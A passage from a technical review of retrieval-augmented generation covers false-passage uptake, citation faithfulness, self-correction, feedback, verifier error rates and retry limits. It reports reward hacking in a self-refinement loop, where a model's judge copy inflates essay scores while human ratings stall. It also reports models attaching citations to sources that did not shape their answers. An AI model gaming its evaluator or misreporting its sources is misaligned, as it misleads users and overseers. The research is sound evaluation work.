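GPT-4o used the passage to correct its own error. It rejected the tenfold overdose but accepted a dose 50% too high, a smaller error that is harder to spot and could still harm a patient.

Across models and subjects, the further the passage was from the model's own answer, the less often the model followed it. The rate of following the passage also fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject, for every 10-point rise in the probability the model had given its own answer.

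Later studies disagree about how strongly a model's memory interferes with its use of a contradicting passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single contradicting passage about 94% to 100% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) found that, on tasks that required using a passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible and contradicted the model's memory than when there was no conflict. The tasks and the wording of the passages differ, so neither result is a fixed property of language models.

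New evidence may have the least effect on a model's answers where retrieval is most needed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied context was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. This fits Gopher's weaker results on recent events.

### False passages

A model should reject a false passage and follow one that corrects its memory. Wu and colleagues measured both. The middle column below covers cases where the model answered correctly from memory and then received a false passage. The last column covers cases where its answer from memory was wrong and the passage was right.

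| Model | Followed the false passage | Followed the correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude and GPT-4o used correct passages equally often, but GPT-4o followed false ones almost twice as often as Claude. A model can therefore get better at rejecting false evidence without getting worse at using correct evidence. Both models are from 2024, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

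A builder can influence how often a model follows retrieved passages without changing the model. GPT-4 followed passages less often when instructed to use reasonable judgment than when instructed to adhere strictly to the text. In a separate run, adding four related documents reduced GPT-4o's use of false passages from 58.2% to 38.3%, perhaps because the other documents made the false one less prominent. However, adding documents also reduced Claude's use of correct passages, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

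Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between the answers given with and without the passage. Their program compared the probability the model gave each answer with its usual level for answers of that kind, and kept the answer that ranked higher. In cases where either GPT-4o's memory or the passage was right, its accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, the share of cases in which it kept its own wrong answer despite a correct passage also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Like REFEED's similar rule, this method needs access to the model's probabilities.

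The figures for GPT-4o allow a rough estimate of how bad the evidence has to be before retrieval does more harm than good. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, and with the correct passage it answered 94.1%. If the passage is false, GPT-4o can be right only when its memory is right and it sticks to its memory, which happens in about 0.467 × 0.327 = 15% of cases. If a share p of passages is false, then

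accuracy ≈ 94.1(1 − p) + 15.3p

This falls below 46.7% only when p exceeds about 0.6. On questions like these, retrieval would help GPT-4o on average even if half the passages were false, though it would also replace many correct answers with wrong ones.

Some false pages are deliberate, like the hot-dog ranking that Thomas Germain published. Wu and colleagues changed single facts in ordinary passages and did not try to persuade the model, so their rates may understate how often a page written to persuade it would succeed.

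### Filtering, ordering and long prompts

Linking and ranking evidence more than tripled LLM-Augmenter's score on Wikipedia questions, but that experiment used the ChatGPT of early 2023. Many newer models accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is unclear whether builders still need to select passages.

The tests with distractors suggest that selecting evidence still matters for some models. With 30 distractors, the prompts averaged about 70,000 tokens. Nearly all fit within the models' context limits, but GPT-4o mini still lost most of its accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini would have gained little from having fewer distractors.

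Pham and colleagues also gave models the useful documents alone, which shows the most that perfect retrieval and filtering could achieve. Even then, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of questions correctly, up from 20.5% when it ran its own searches, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 49.2% correctly, up from 15.4%. These gains include the benefit of finding the right documents, so filtering alone would achieve less.

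Keeping only the top passage can also be risky. In the ClashEval tests, adding four related documents made both Claude and GPT-4o less likely to follow a false passage. When the passage was correct, the same additions lowered Claude's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3% and GPT-4o's from 94.1% to 92.2%. A filter should therefore keep only the top result if that result is usually right.

Passage order seems to matter less than it used to. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long prompt, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Pham and colleagues found no such pattern in 2025. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy changed little with the position of the useful document, and Llama 4 Scout did slightly better when the document came late. There is little reason to reorder passages for models like these, although a builder can easily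 test whether order matters for a new model.

There is less evidence about re-ranking and compression. Rashtchian and Juan say that a re-ranker based on sufficient context improves accuracy in Google's cloud service, but they give no figures. Shortening the prompt also reduces delay, which is a reason to filter passages even when the extra ones don't affect accuracy. *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) selects passages for this reason, since each added document makes the prompt longer and the response slower.

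### Whether the model used the source it cites

Many systems now add citations so that readers can check an answer. But a model may answer from memory and then attach a page that supports the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it.

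They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to cite its sources, on questions from Natural Questions:

1. The model answers from five passages and cites some of them. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, it answers Carl Weathers and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The program adds the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that doesn't support the claim, such as one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
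3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the same words.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else. These percentages exclude answers in which the original words did not reappear. Including them would lower the 57% to 39% (273 of 702 trials).

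The paper's summary describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is more than the test shows. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited passages 1 and 2 and added the Nixon passage, so the first two citations could have been faithful. The test shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show where the original answer came from.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original. They also measured how often the model cited the same passage when they added nothing to it. Adding four words to a relevant passage that the model had not cited moved the citation to that passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1%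 on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions about web pages.

The added control made a large difference in one version of the test. Khan and Bhuyan altered a passage that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, and counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. The model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words, it cited the passage 100% of the time, because they had chosen passages that it already cited. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the same words, so this flaw does not explain their 55%.

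Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Two were statistically indistinguishable from the original model, and the third scored three points lower on the web questions. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and the agents were given fixed passages instead of running their own searches. But rewarding correct answers does not reward a model for citing the passage it used.

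A more charitable interpretation is that a model citing an altered passage is following the instruction to answer from the text, since the passage does contain the words the program added. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how many cases it explains.

A more direct test would change the relevant fact in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. ClashEval does this, although it doesn't examine citations. When GPT-4o switched from a correct answer to the false one in the passage, the passage must have caused the change. When it kept its original answer, it may have relied on memory, or read the passage and judged it wrong.

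The difference between answering from a document and citing it afterwards matters most when the document changes. An assistant that answers from memory and then cites the staff handbook may give the same answers after the organisation updates the handbook. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a similar problem in law, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that had no effect on its verdict. Checking that the source exists and supports the claim would not reveal this.

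### What these designs can and cannot show

Experiments that alter a passage and repeat the question can show that the passage caused a change in the answer. *Sufficient Context* mostly sorts existing questions by the quality of their evidence, so differences between its groups may also reflect how hard the questions are. A stronger design would delete the sentence that contains the answer and repeat the question.

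None of these experiments gives an error rate for ordinary use. Pham and colleagues chose the Seal-0 questions because certain models failed them, so those models' scores of zero result from the selection. The set is also small. OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% on it at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the gap between medium and high is three questions. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more false passages than a normal search would return. Estimating the harm from false evidence in practice would require knowing how often a particular retriever returns it.

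The experiments also end with the model's first answer, with no verifier or request to revise. They can't show whether a second attempt would make a model return to a correct answer from memory or rely even more on a bad passage.

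## Experiments that vary the feedback

LLM-Augmenter's standard message after a failed check doesn't identify what was wrong with the answer. Later experiments varied the feedback, from a bare request to reconsider to instructions for fixing the answer. Revision helped mainly when the feedback contained something the model didn't already have.

### Reconsidering without outside information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the least informative kind of feedback. A model answered a question, reviewed its own answer for problems, and answered again with the review in the prompt. It had no search results, and nobody told it whether its answer was right. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; CommonSenseQA, which is multiple choice; and HotpotQA, from which the model had to answer 100 questions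 from memory.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
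| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |

No score rose after a review. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the GSM8K problems, so its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of 13 correct answers. GPT-3.5's sharp fall on CommonSenseQA is probably due to the wrong options, which are often plausible enough that asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them. Rewording the request made little difference to GPT-4-Turbo, a later version, which started at 91.5% on GSM8K and scored between 88.0% and 91.0% under three different review prompts.

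For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, as in some earlier papers. This prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, it also gives the model extra guesses at every question it got wrong, so the rise from 75.8% to 89.7% is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 can find its own mistakes.

Some other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write a text using a given list of concepts, and self-correction raised its score from 44.0 to 67.0. The feedback contained fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

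*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same two flaws, known answers and weak first prompts, in several well-known papers. The survey, which covers work up to May 2024, found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks with feedback from prompting alone. CRITIC without its search tool was among the failures. The exceptions were tasks whose answers split into parts that a model can check one at a time. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after large-scale training in self-correction. Some current models have had such training, so the scores from 2023 are mainly of historical interest.

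The survey also objects to experiments, such as RARR's, that allow a search only after the draft is written, because the same search could have improved the draft. By that standard, LLM-Augmenter's feedback should be judged by the few points it added when ChatGPT already had the retrieved evidence.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, went to the other extreme and made the feedback as good as they could. A model answered a question, and a program compared the answer with the key. If it was wrong, the model received feedback and tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. It had up to ten attempts. The feedback came in three levels:

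1. A bare statement that the answer is wrong.
2. An explanation by the same model, which saw the correct answer, and the worked solution if there was one, while writing it.
3. An explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which saw the same material.

A filter replaced the correct answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in the feedback. Three Llama models from Meta and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking) answered the questions. The nine tests included two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

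More detailed feedback improved the results. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Llama 4 Maverick ended at 96.5% with the most detailed feedback, 10.6 points higher than with the bare statement. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it ended at 73.3%, which was 26.7 points higher, but this is a difference of only eight problems out of 30.

Most of the models' gains came in the first two to four attempts. Accuracy then levelled off below the target on all nine tests, including TriviaQA and PopQA. The target is the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback, with an allowance for poor feedback. On AIME, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points short of the target.

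Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify why Claude still got some questions wrong at the end. People who checked a sample agreed with its labels 96% of the time. On TriviaQA, o4-mini attributed 72.4% of the remaining errors to resistance, meaning that Claude failed to use clear feedback, and 25.0% to poor feedback. When Claude used extended thinking, the figures were 71.7% and 28.3%. Resistance was also the largest category on the other three tests in this analysis, at 63% to 100%.

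On factual questions, a model may fail because it never learned the answer, rather than because it resists feedback. A hint can rule out a wrong name without supplying the right one. The instructions to o4-mini included an option for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the published breakdown doesn't list it separately. Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence of resistance. GPQA has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would need at most four attempts. With ten attempts and the bare statement, Maverick reached only 85.9%. Models often kept choosing the same one or two options, no matter how many times those were rejected.

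The model may sometimes have been right to keep its answer. In the paper's example, a question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answers wheat and cites Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. It answers wheat again after receiving feedback to look for an earlier crop. The answer key looks doubtful, since histories of the Green Revolution usually start with Borlaug's wheat.

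The researchers could not explain the resistance to feedback. A model's confidence in its first answer didn't predict how much it would improve, and on PopQA, Llama 3.3's accuracy was not consistently related to how famous the people and things in the question were. Of the 105 TriviaQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, only 14 were failed by all three, so trying a different model may work better than asking the same one a tenth time. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any that had already failed improved accuracy, but it still fell short of the target.

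### Naming the fault or only reporting one

A more recent experiment makes feedback look much more effective. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took o3's responses to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and planted a small error in each. One kind of error swapped a name for a related one, such as "numpy" for "pandas". Another deleted a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts. Two models then tried to improve the responses with different amounts of feedback, and a stronger model judged whether they had removed the planted error.

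| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the response | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The paper's text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with instructions for the fix.)

Without feedback, Gemini left 13.7% of the errors uncorrected. Telling it how to fix them reduced that share by about two thirds, while telling it only that something was wrong reduced it by about a quarter. The proportional reductions were similar for Qwen, a much smaller model. In 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about a response, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because the judge's verdicts on real conversations agreed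 only weakly with a person's.

The two studies' results are compatible because the feedback and the errors differed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues let the feedback contain the correction, so the model often only had to copy it into the response. Jiang and colleagues withheld the answer, so the model had to work it out from hints. The errors in the first study were planted in otherwise sound responses, and Gemini could remove most of them without help. Jiang and colleagues counted the failures that remained after up to nine rounds of help.

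This suggests that a system that retrieves evidence should quote the passage that contradicts the draft in its feedback and name the claim it contradicts. LLM-Augmenter's fixed message is closer to the bare statement. The later results also suggest that ChatGPT's criticism of its own drafts scored no better because ChatGPT had no more information as a critic than as the writer.

Every response in the planted-error experiment contained an error, so the results can't show how often mistaken criticism would make a good answer worse, which depends on the verifier.

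### How often verifiers are wrong

The best-known test of groundedness verifiers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets. Each of its 29,320 test items pairs a claim with a document, and people have labelled whether the document supports the claim. Verifiers are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so random guessing scores 50%.

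Progress on this test has been slow. *ThinknCheck* (April 2026) reports 75.9% for GPT-4o, 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B (a small model trained for the task), and 78.1% for its own model with a billion weights. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) reports 79.5% for a system that combines the verdicts of three commercial models, the same score as the best single model on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they fixed its design before the test and ran each test claim once.

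They also report the verifier's two kinds of error separately: false accepts, which are unsupported claims it accepts, and false rejects, which are supported claims it rejects.

| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised model A | 33.4% | 10.9% |
| Specialised model B | 33.7% | 11.6% |
| General-purpose frontier model (on a sample of 2,992 claims) | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| GauntletScore, which combines all three | 22.8% | 18.1% |

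On average, the specialised models accept a third of the unsupported claims. The stricter verifiers accept about a fifth, but they also reject more supported claims. Error rates differ widely between datasets. On ExpertQA, which has long answers to specialists' questions, GauntletScore wrongly accepts 40.5% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 39.5% of supported ones, which is not much better than guessing.

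How much these errors matter depends on how common unsupported claims are. In RAGTruth, the dataset closest to the systems described here, people marked 1,269 of 16,371 claims as unsupported, or about 8%. At its published rates, GauntletScore would accept about 120 of these. Fewer than 1% of the claims it accepts would be unsupported, so it works well as a filter. But it would also reject about 2,300 supported claims along with 1,150 unsupported ones, so two out of three rejections would be false alarms. For model A, slightly more than half of rejections would be false alarms. If every rejection leads to a revision, most revisions will be to supported claims.

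A model is also more likely to fail as a verifier on errors that it can't fix without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had removed the planted error. Gemini picked the right one 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error without feedback, and 72.2% when it needed feedback to do so. A second check therefore gives less protection when the writer and verifier are the same model or closely related ones.

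### Revising against a flawed score

A model that repeatedly revises its answer to satisfy a verifier may raise the verifier's score without improving the answer, a problem called reward hacking. It usually comes up in training, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports it in a loop that never changed the model's weights.

One experiment started with 23 college application essays written by students. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, another copy rewrote it, and the loop ran five times. Three people then scored each version using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

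With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or declined later. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but the human scores for its essays were still rising at the end.

A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the model was not simply a generous judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when judge and writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that with a shared history, the two copies come to misread the rubric in the same way. The effect may be weaker in a retrieval system, because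 factual support, unlike essay quality, is mostly not a matter of taste. Still, showing the verifier only the current draft and the evidence has no drawback.

A fixed formula can't drift in this way, but a model can still satisfy it without improving, as LLM-Augmenter's longer travel answers suggest.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions with right and wrong answers. Its models answered questions about medical images and revised their answers over five rounds of self-checking. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The verifier accepted a wrong answer at some point for 87.7% of the questions a model initially got wrong. A better verifier reduced that share to 42.7% and gave higher final accuracy on all five datasets.

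### When another round lowers accuracy

Revision can repair wrong answers and damage right ones. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe the balance with two rates: α, the chance that a revision makes a wrong answer right, and β, the chance that it makes a right answer wrong. If a share Q of the answers is right and the program revises all of them, accuracy changes by

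(1 − Q)α − Qβ

Suppose each round of revision fixes half the wrong answers (α = 0.5) and breaks a tenth of the right ones (β = 0.1). At 70% accuracy, another round gains 15 points and loses 7, for a net gain of 8. At 90%, it gains 5 and loses 9. Another round lowers accuracy when the current accuracy Q is above α/(α + β), here 83%.

The researchers measured these rates for small open models on mathematics, code and tool use. In a favourable setting, the break-even point was about 95%, and five compulsory revisions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 74.0% to 87.5%. In stress tests, the break-even point was as low as 29%. With a deliberately mismatched prompt, the same five revisions lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. The stress tests are artificial, and few builders would revise every answer five times regardless of the verdict. Stopping once most of eight checks accepted the answer kept accuracy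 at 69.0%. The researchers' stopping rule, which estimates whether another round is worthwhile, reached 72.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from not revising.

The verifier only partly protected against the damage. Over five rounds, revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one at least once on 55% of the problems in the stress test. In about a quarter of these revisions, most of the checks accepted the wrong answer.

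In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) show how much revision depends on the source of the verdict on an answer. They ran several revision methods on nine tests with Llama 3.1-8B. The model averaged 64.2% when it was given a few solved examples and produced a single answer.

| Method | What decides whether to revise | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | The answer key | 70.5% | 75.5% |
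| ST CoT | The model's uncertainty | 64.2% | 60.1% |
| ProCo | The model's answer to a checking question | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Self-Refine | The model's own critique | 53.8% | 50.9% |

Extra rounds helped when the methods used the answer key, but without it they made two of the three methods worse, and none beat the single answer by a meaningful margin. When Li and colleagues randomly reversed a growing share of the feedback from the key, Reflexion's accuracy dropped sharply.

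Their own method reached 68.1% without the answer key. It retrieves notes that a stronger model wrote in advance about errors on similar questions, which brings in outside information. The model being corrected then answers again from scratch instead of editing its rejected answer. Starting over seems to help. On a hard version of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 64.0% when it started over with the notes and 53.6% when it used them to correct its old answer. These are arithmetic problems, where an early mistake carries through to the end, so the advantage may not hold for a system that answers from documents, and its builder would have to test both versions.

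## Retrying until a verifier accepts: the mathematical limit

The simplest response to a rejected draft is to ask the model for another, and to repeat this until the verifier accepts one. The program will still deliver some wrong answers, however many times it retries, because the verifier accepts some wrong drafts. A short calculation gives the upper limit on what retrying can achieve.

### The formula and its ceiling

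Suppose the model writes each draft without seeing earlier ones, and the program delivers the first draft that the verifier accepts. For a given question, let p be the chance that a draft is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right draft, and f the false-accept rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each try delivers a right answer with probability a = tp and a wrong one with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a draft with probability s = tp + f(1 − p).

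The program makes a second try only if the verifier rejects the first draft, which has probability 1 − s. The second try therefore adds (1 − s)a to the chance of delivering a right answer, the third adds (1 − s)²a, and so on. Over at most N tries, the sum is

P(right answer delivered) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of N drafts. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the ceiling is a/s. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a program that writes all N drafts first and then picks an accepted one at random. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same ceiling from Bayes' rule.

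If p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, then a = 0.54 and s = 0.66. These values of t and f are close to the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured for specialised groundedness verifiers.

| Most tries allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 12% | 34% |
| 2 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| No limit | 82% | 18% | 0% |

In every row, 82% of the delivered answers are right, so retrying makes the program answer more often but not more reliably. The improvement over the model's own 60% comes entirely from the check. Retries add one wrong answer for every 4.5 right ones, so if an abstention counts as zero, retrying is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

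With a single try, checking lowers the share of right answers, here from 60% to 54%, because the verifier rejects some correct drafts and the program has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar found a larger loss with an AI agent that repairs software, which fixed 32.5% of problems in one unchecked attempt but only 25.1% when a verifier could reject the attempt.

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted draft is right are

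p/(1 − p) × t/f

In the example, the model's odds of being right are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the verifier multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%. For a hard question with p = 0.1, the same verifier turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 3, so the ceiling is 25%. Three tries at that question produce a right answer 18% of the time and a wrong one 55% of the time. To raise the ceiling to 95% with t unchanged, the false-accept rate would have to fall to about 7% for the easier question and 0.5% for the hard one.

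The program also needs a rule for when the verifier rejects every draft. Abstaining is usually better than sending a rejected draft, which has an 18% chance of being right in the main example and less than a 2% chance for the hard question.

If the verifier produces a score, the builder can make it stricter by raising the threshold. This normally lowers both t and f, and the ceiling rises if f falls by a larger proportion. For example, suppose p = 0.6 and a stricter threshold gives t = 0.6 and f = 0.1. The ceiling rises from 82% to 90%, but the average number of tries until a draft passes, 1/s, rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If the program stops after three tries, it delivers a right answer less often than before (71% of the time instead of 79%), but it also delivers fewer than half as many wrong answers.

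Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy gained from the first increases in a verifier's strictness can't be used to predict where accuracy will level off. In one of their tests, on a single school mathematics problem, verifiers that gave similar results at lenient thresholds diverged as the thresholds became stricter. A builder therefore has to test the verifier at the threshold the system will use.

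### Easy and hard questions together

The formula applies to a single question. A real system receives a mix of easy and hard questions, and most of its retries go to the hard ones because drafts for easy questions usually pass on the first try.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the consequences for computer code. Models wrote short programs for two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The verifier was each task's original unit tests, which run the program on a few sample inputs. Much larger sets of tests then checked whether the accepted programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also dropped everything after the decimal point passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger set.

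Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those the verifier accepted. Even with unlimited retries, many models could not match the accuracy GPT-4o achieved with a single program.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each run one point for a correct program, nothing for no program, and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, even though the score ignored computing time. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero tries. The best limit also depends on the model, because the share of wrong programs rose steeply with more tries for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models.

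A simplified version of their data shows why extra tries become harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they classed 58% of tasks as easy and the rest as hard. The chance of a correct program was 87% on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. They assumed the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following results, as percentages of all tasks.

| Try | Right programs added | Wrong programs added |
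|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |

By the third try, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and retrying adds more errors than successes. With unlimited tries, 72% of tasks would end with a correct program. Putting the model's average success rate of 56% into the formula gives 84%, which is too high because it treats every task as equally hard. A builder should estimate the limit separately for easy and hard tasks and then average the two.

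Iyengar found similar unevenness in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries at a problem would have included at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### Revising instead of starting again

LLM-Augmenter and CRITIC give the model feedback instead of asking for an unrelated draft, so p, t and f can all change between tries. The table uses the earlier example, with p = 0.6 and two tries. In the second row, feedback makes the new draft more likely to be right. In the third, it leaves p unchanged but makes the remaining errors twice as likely to pass the check.

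| Second draft | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 72.4% | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| Feedback raises p to 0.8 | 78.5% | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| Feedback raises f to 0.6 | 72.4% | 20.2% | 7.5% |

The verifier accepts 78% of second drafts in both rows with feedback. A builder who monitors only the pass rate can't distinguish feedback that improves answers from feedback that makes errors harder to catch. The second kind could well occur, because the judge's scores in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment kept rising after human scores had levelled off.

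Feedback can't correct a wrong draft that the verifier has already accepted. In this example, 12% of first drafts are wrong but pass the check, so at most 88% of the program's answers could be right, even if every second draft were perfect. Better feedback can raise the result above the 82% ceiling for independent drafts, but going beyond 88% would require better first drafts or a better verifier.

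Retrying also helps little when the model keeps making the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied factual questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all of 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones. When a question produces a self-consistent error, p is close to zero. If the verifier rejects the answer, the program will probably keep getting it until it runs out of tries.

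Comparing repeated answers, as Kalai and colleagues did on SimpleQA, does not catch self-consistent errors, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. One such method, tested on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, scored 0.92 at separating correct answers from errors that varied between attempts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.52 on self-consistent errors. Using a different model as a checker or second writer is more promising. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

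Some loops have no verifier and revise every answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a different ceiling for them. If the chances of repairing a wrong answer (α) and breaking a right one (β) stay the same in every round, accuracy after n rounds is

C − (1 − α − β)^n × (C − starting accuracy), where C = α/(α + β)

C is the break-even accuracy that Wu, Shen and colleagues described. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, as before, an initial accuracy of 70% rises to 78% after one round and 81% after two, while an initial accuracy of 90% falls to 86% and then 84%. Both approach 83%. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. Their predictions closely matched the results for eight models on eight datasets. They asked the models the same question again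 without giving them outside feedback, so the rates may not stay constant in a loop that retrieves new evidence.

### Asking more judges

A majority vote among several language models judging each draft lowers the false-accept rate only if the models make different mistakes.

Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that one judge accepts a right draft and a wrong draft, and T_k and F_k the same chances for a majority of k judges. The ceiling depends on the ratio of these chances, so Iyengar shows that extra judges lower it exactly when

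F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

They make accepted answers less reliable when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong drafts by a larger factor than that of right drafts.

In Iyengar's worked example, 60% of wrong drafts are convincing and fool each judge 75% of the time, while the other 40% fool each judge 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47% of wrong drafts. A very large panel accepts 60%, because it almost always accepts the convincing ones and rejects the others. If every judge accepts the same 90% of right drafts and rejects the rest, the panel also accepts 90% of right drafts. When 40% of drafts are right (p = 0.4), replacing the single judge with the panel therefore lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 56% to 50%.

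The ceiling can rise even when the false-accept rate rises. Suppose instead that each judge has a 60% chance of accepting any right draft. A large panel then accepts nearly all right drafts, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though the panel still accepts more wrong drafts than one judge does.

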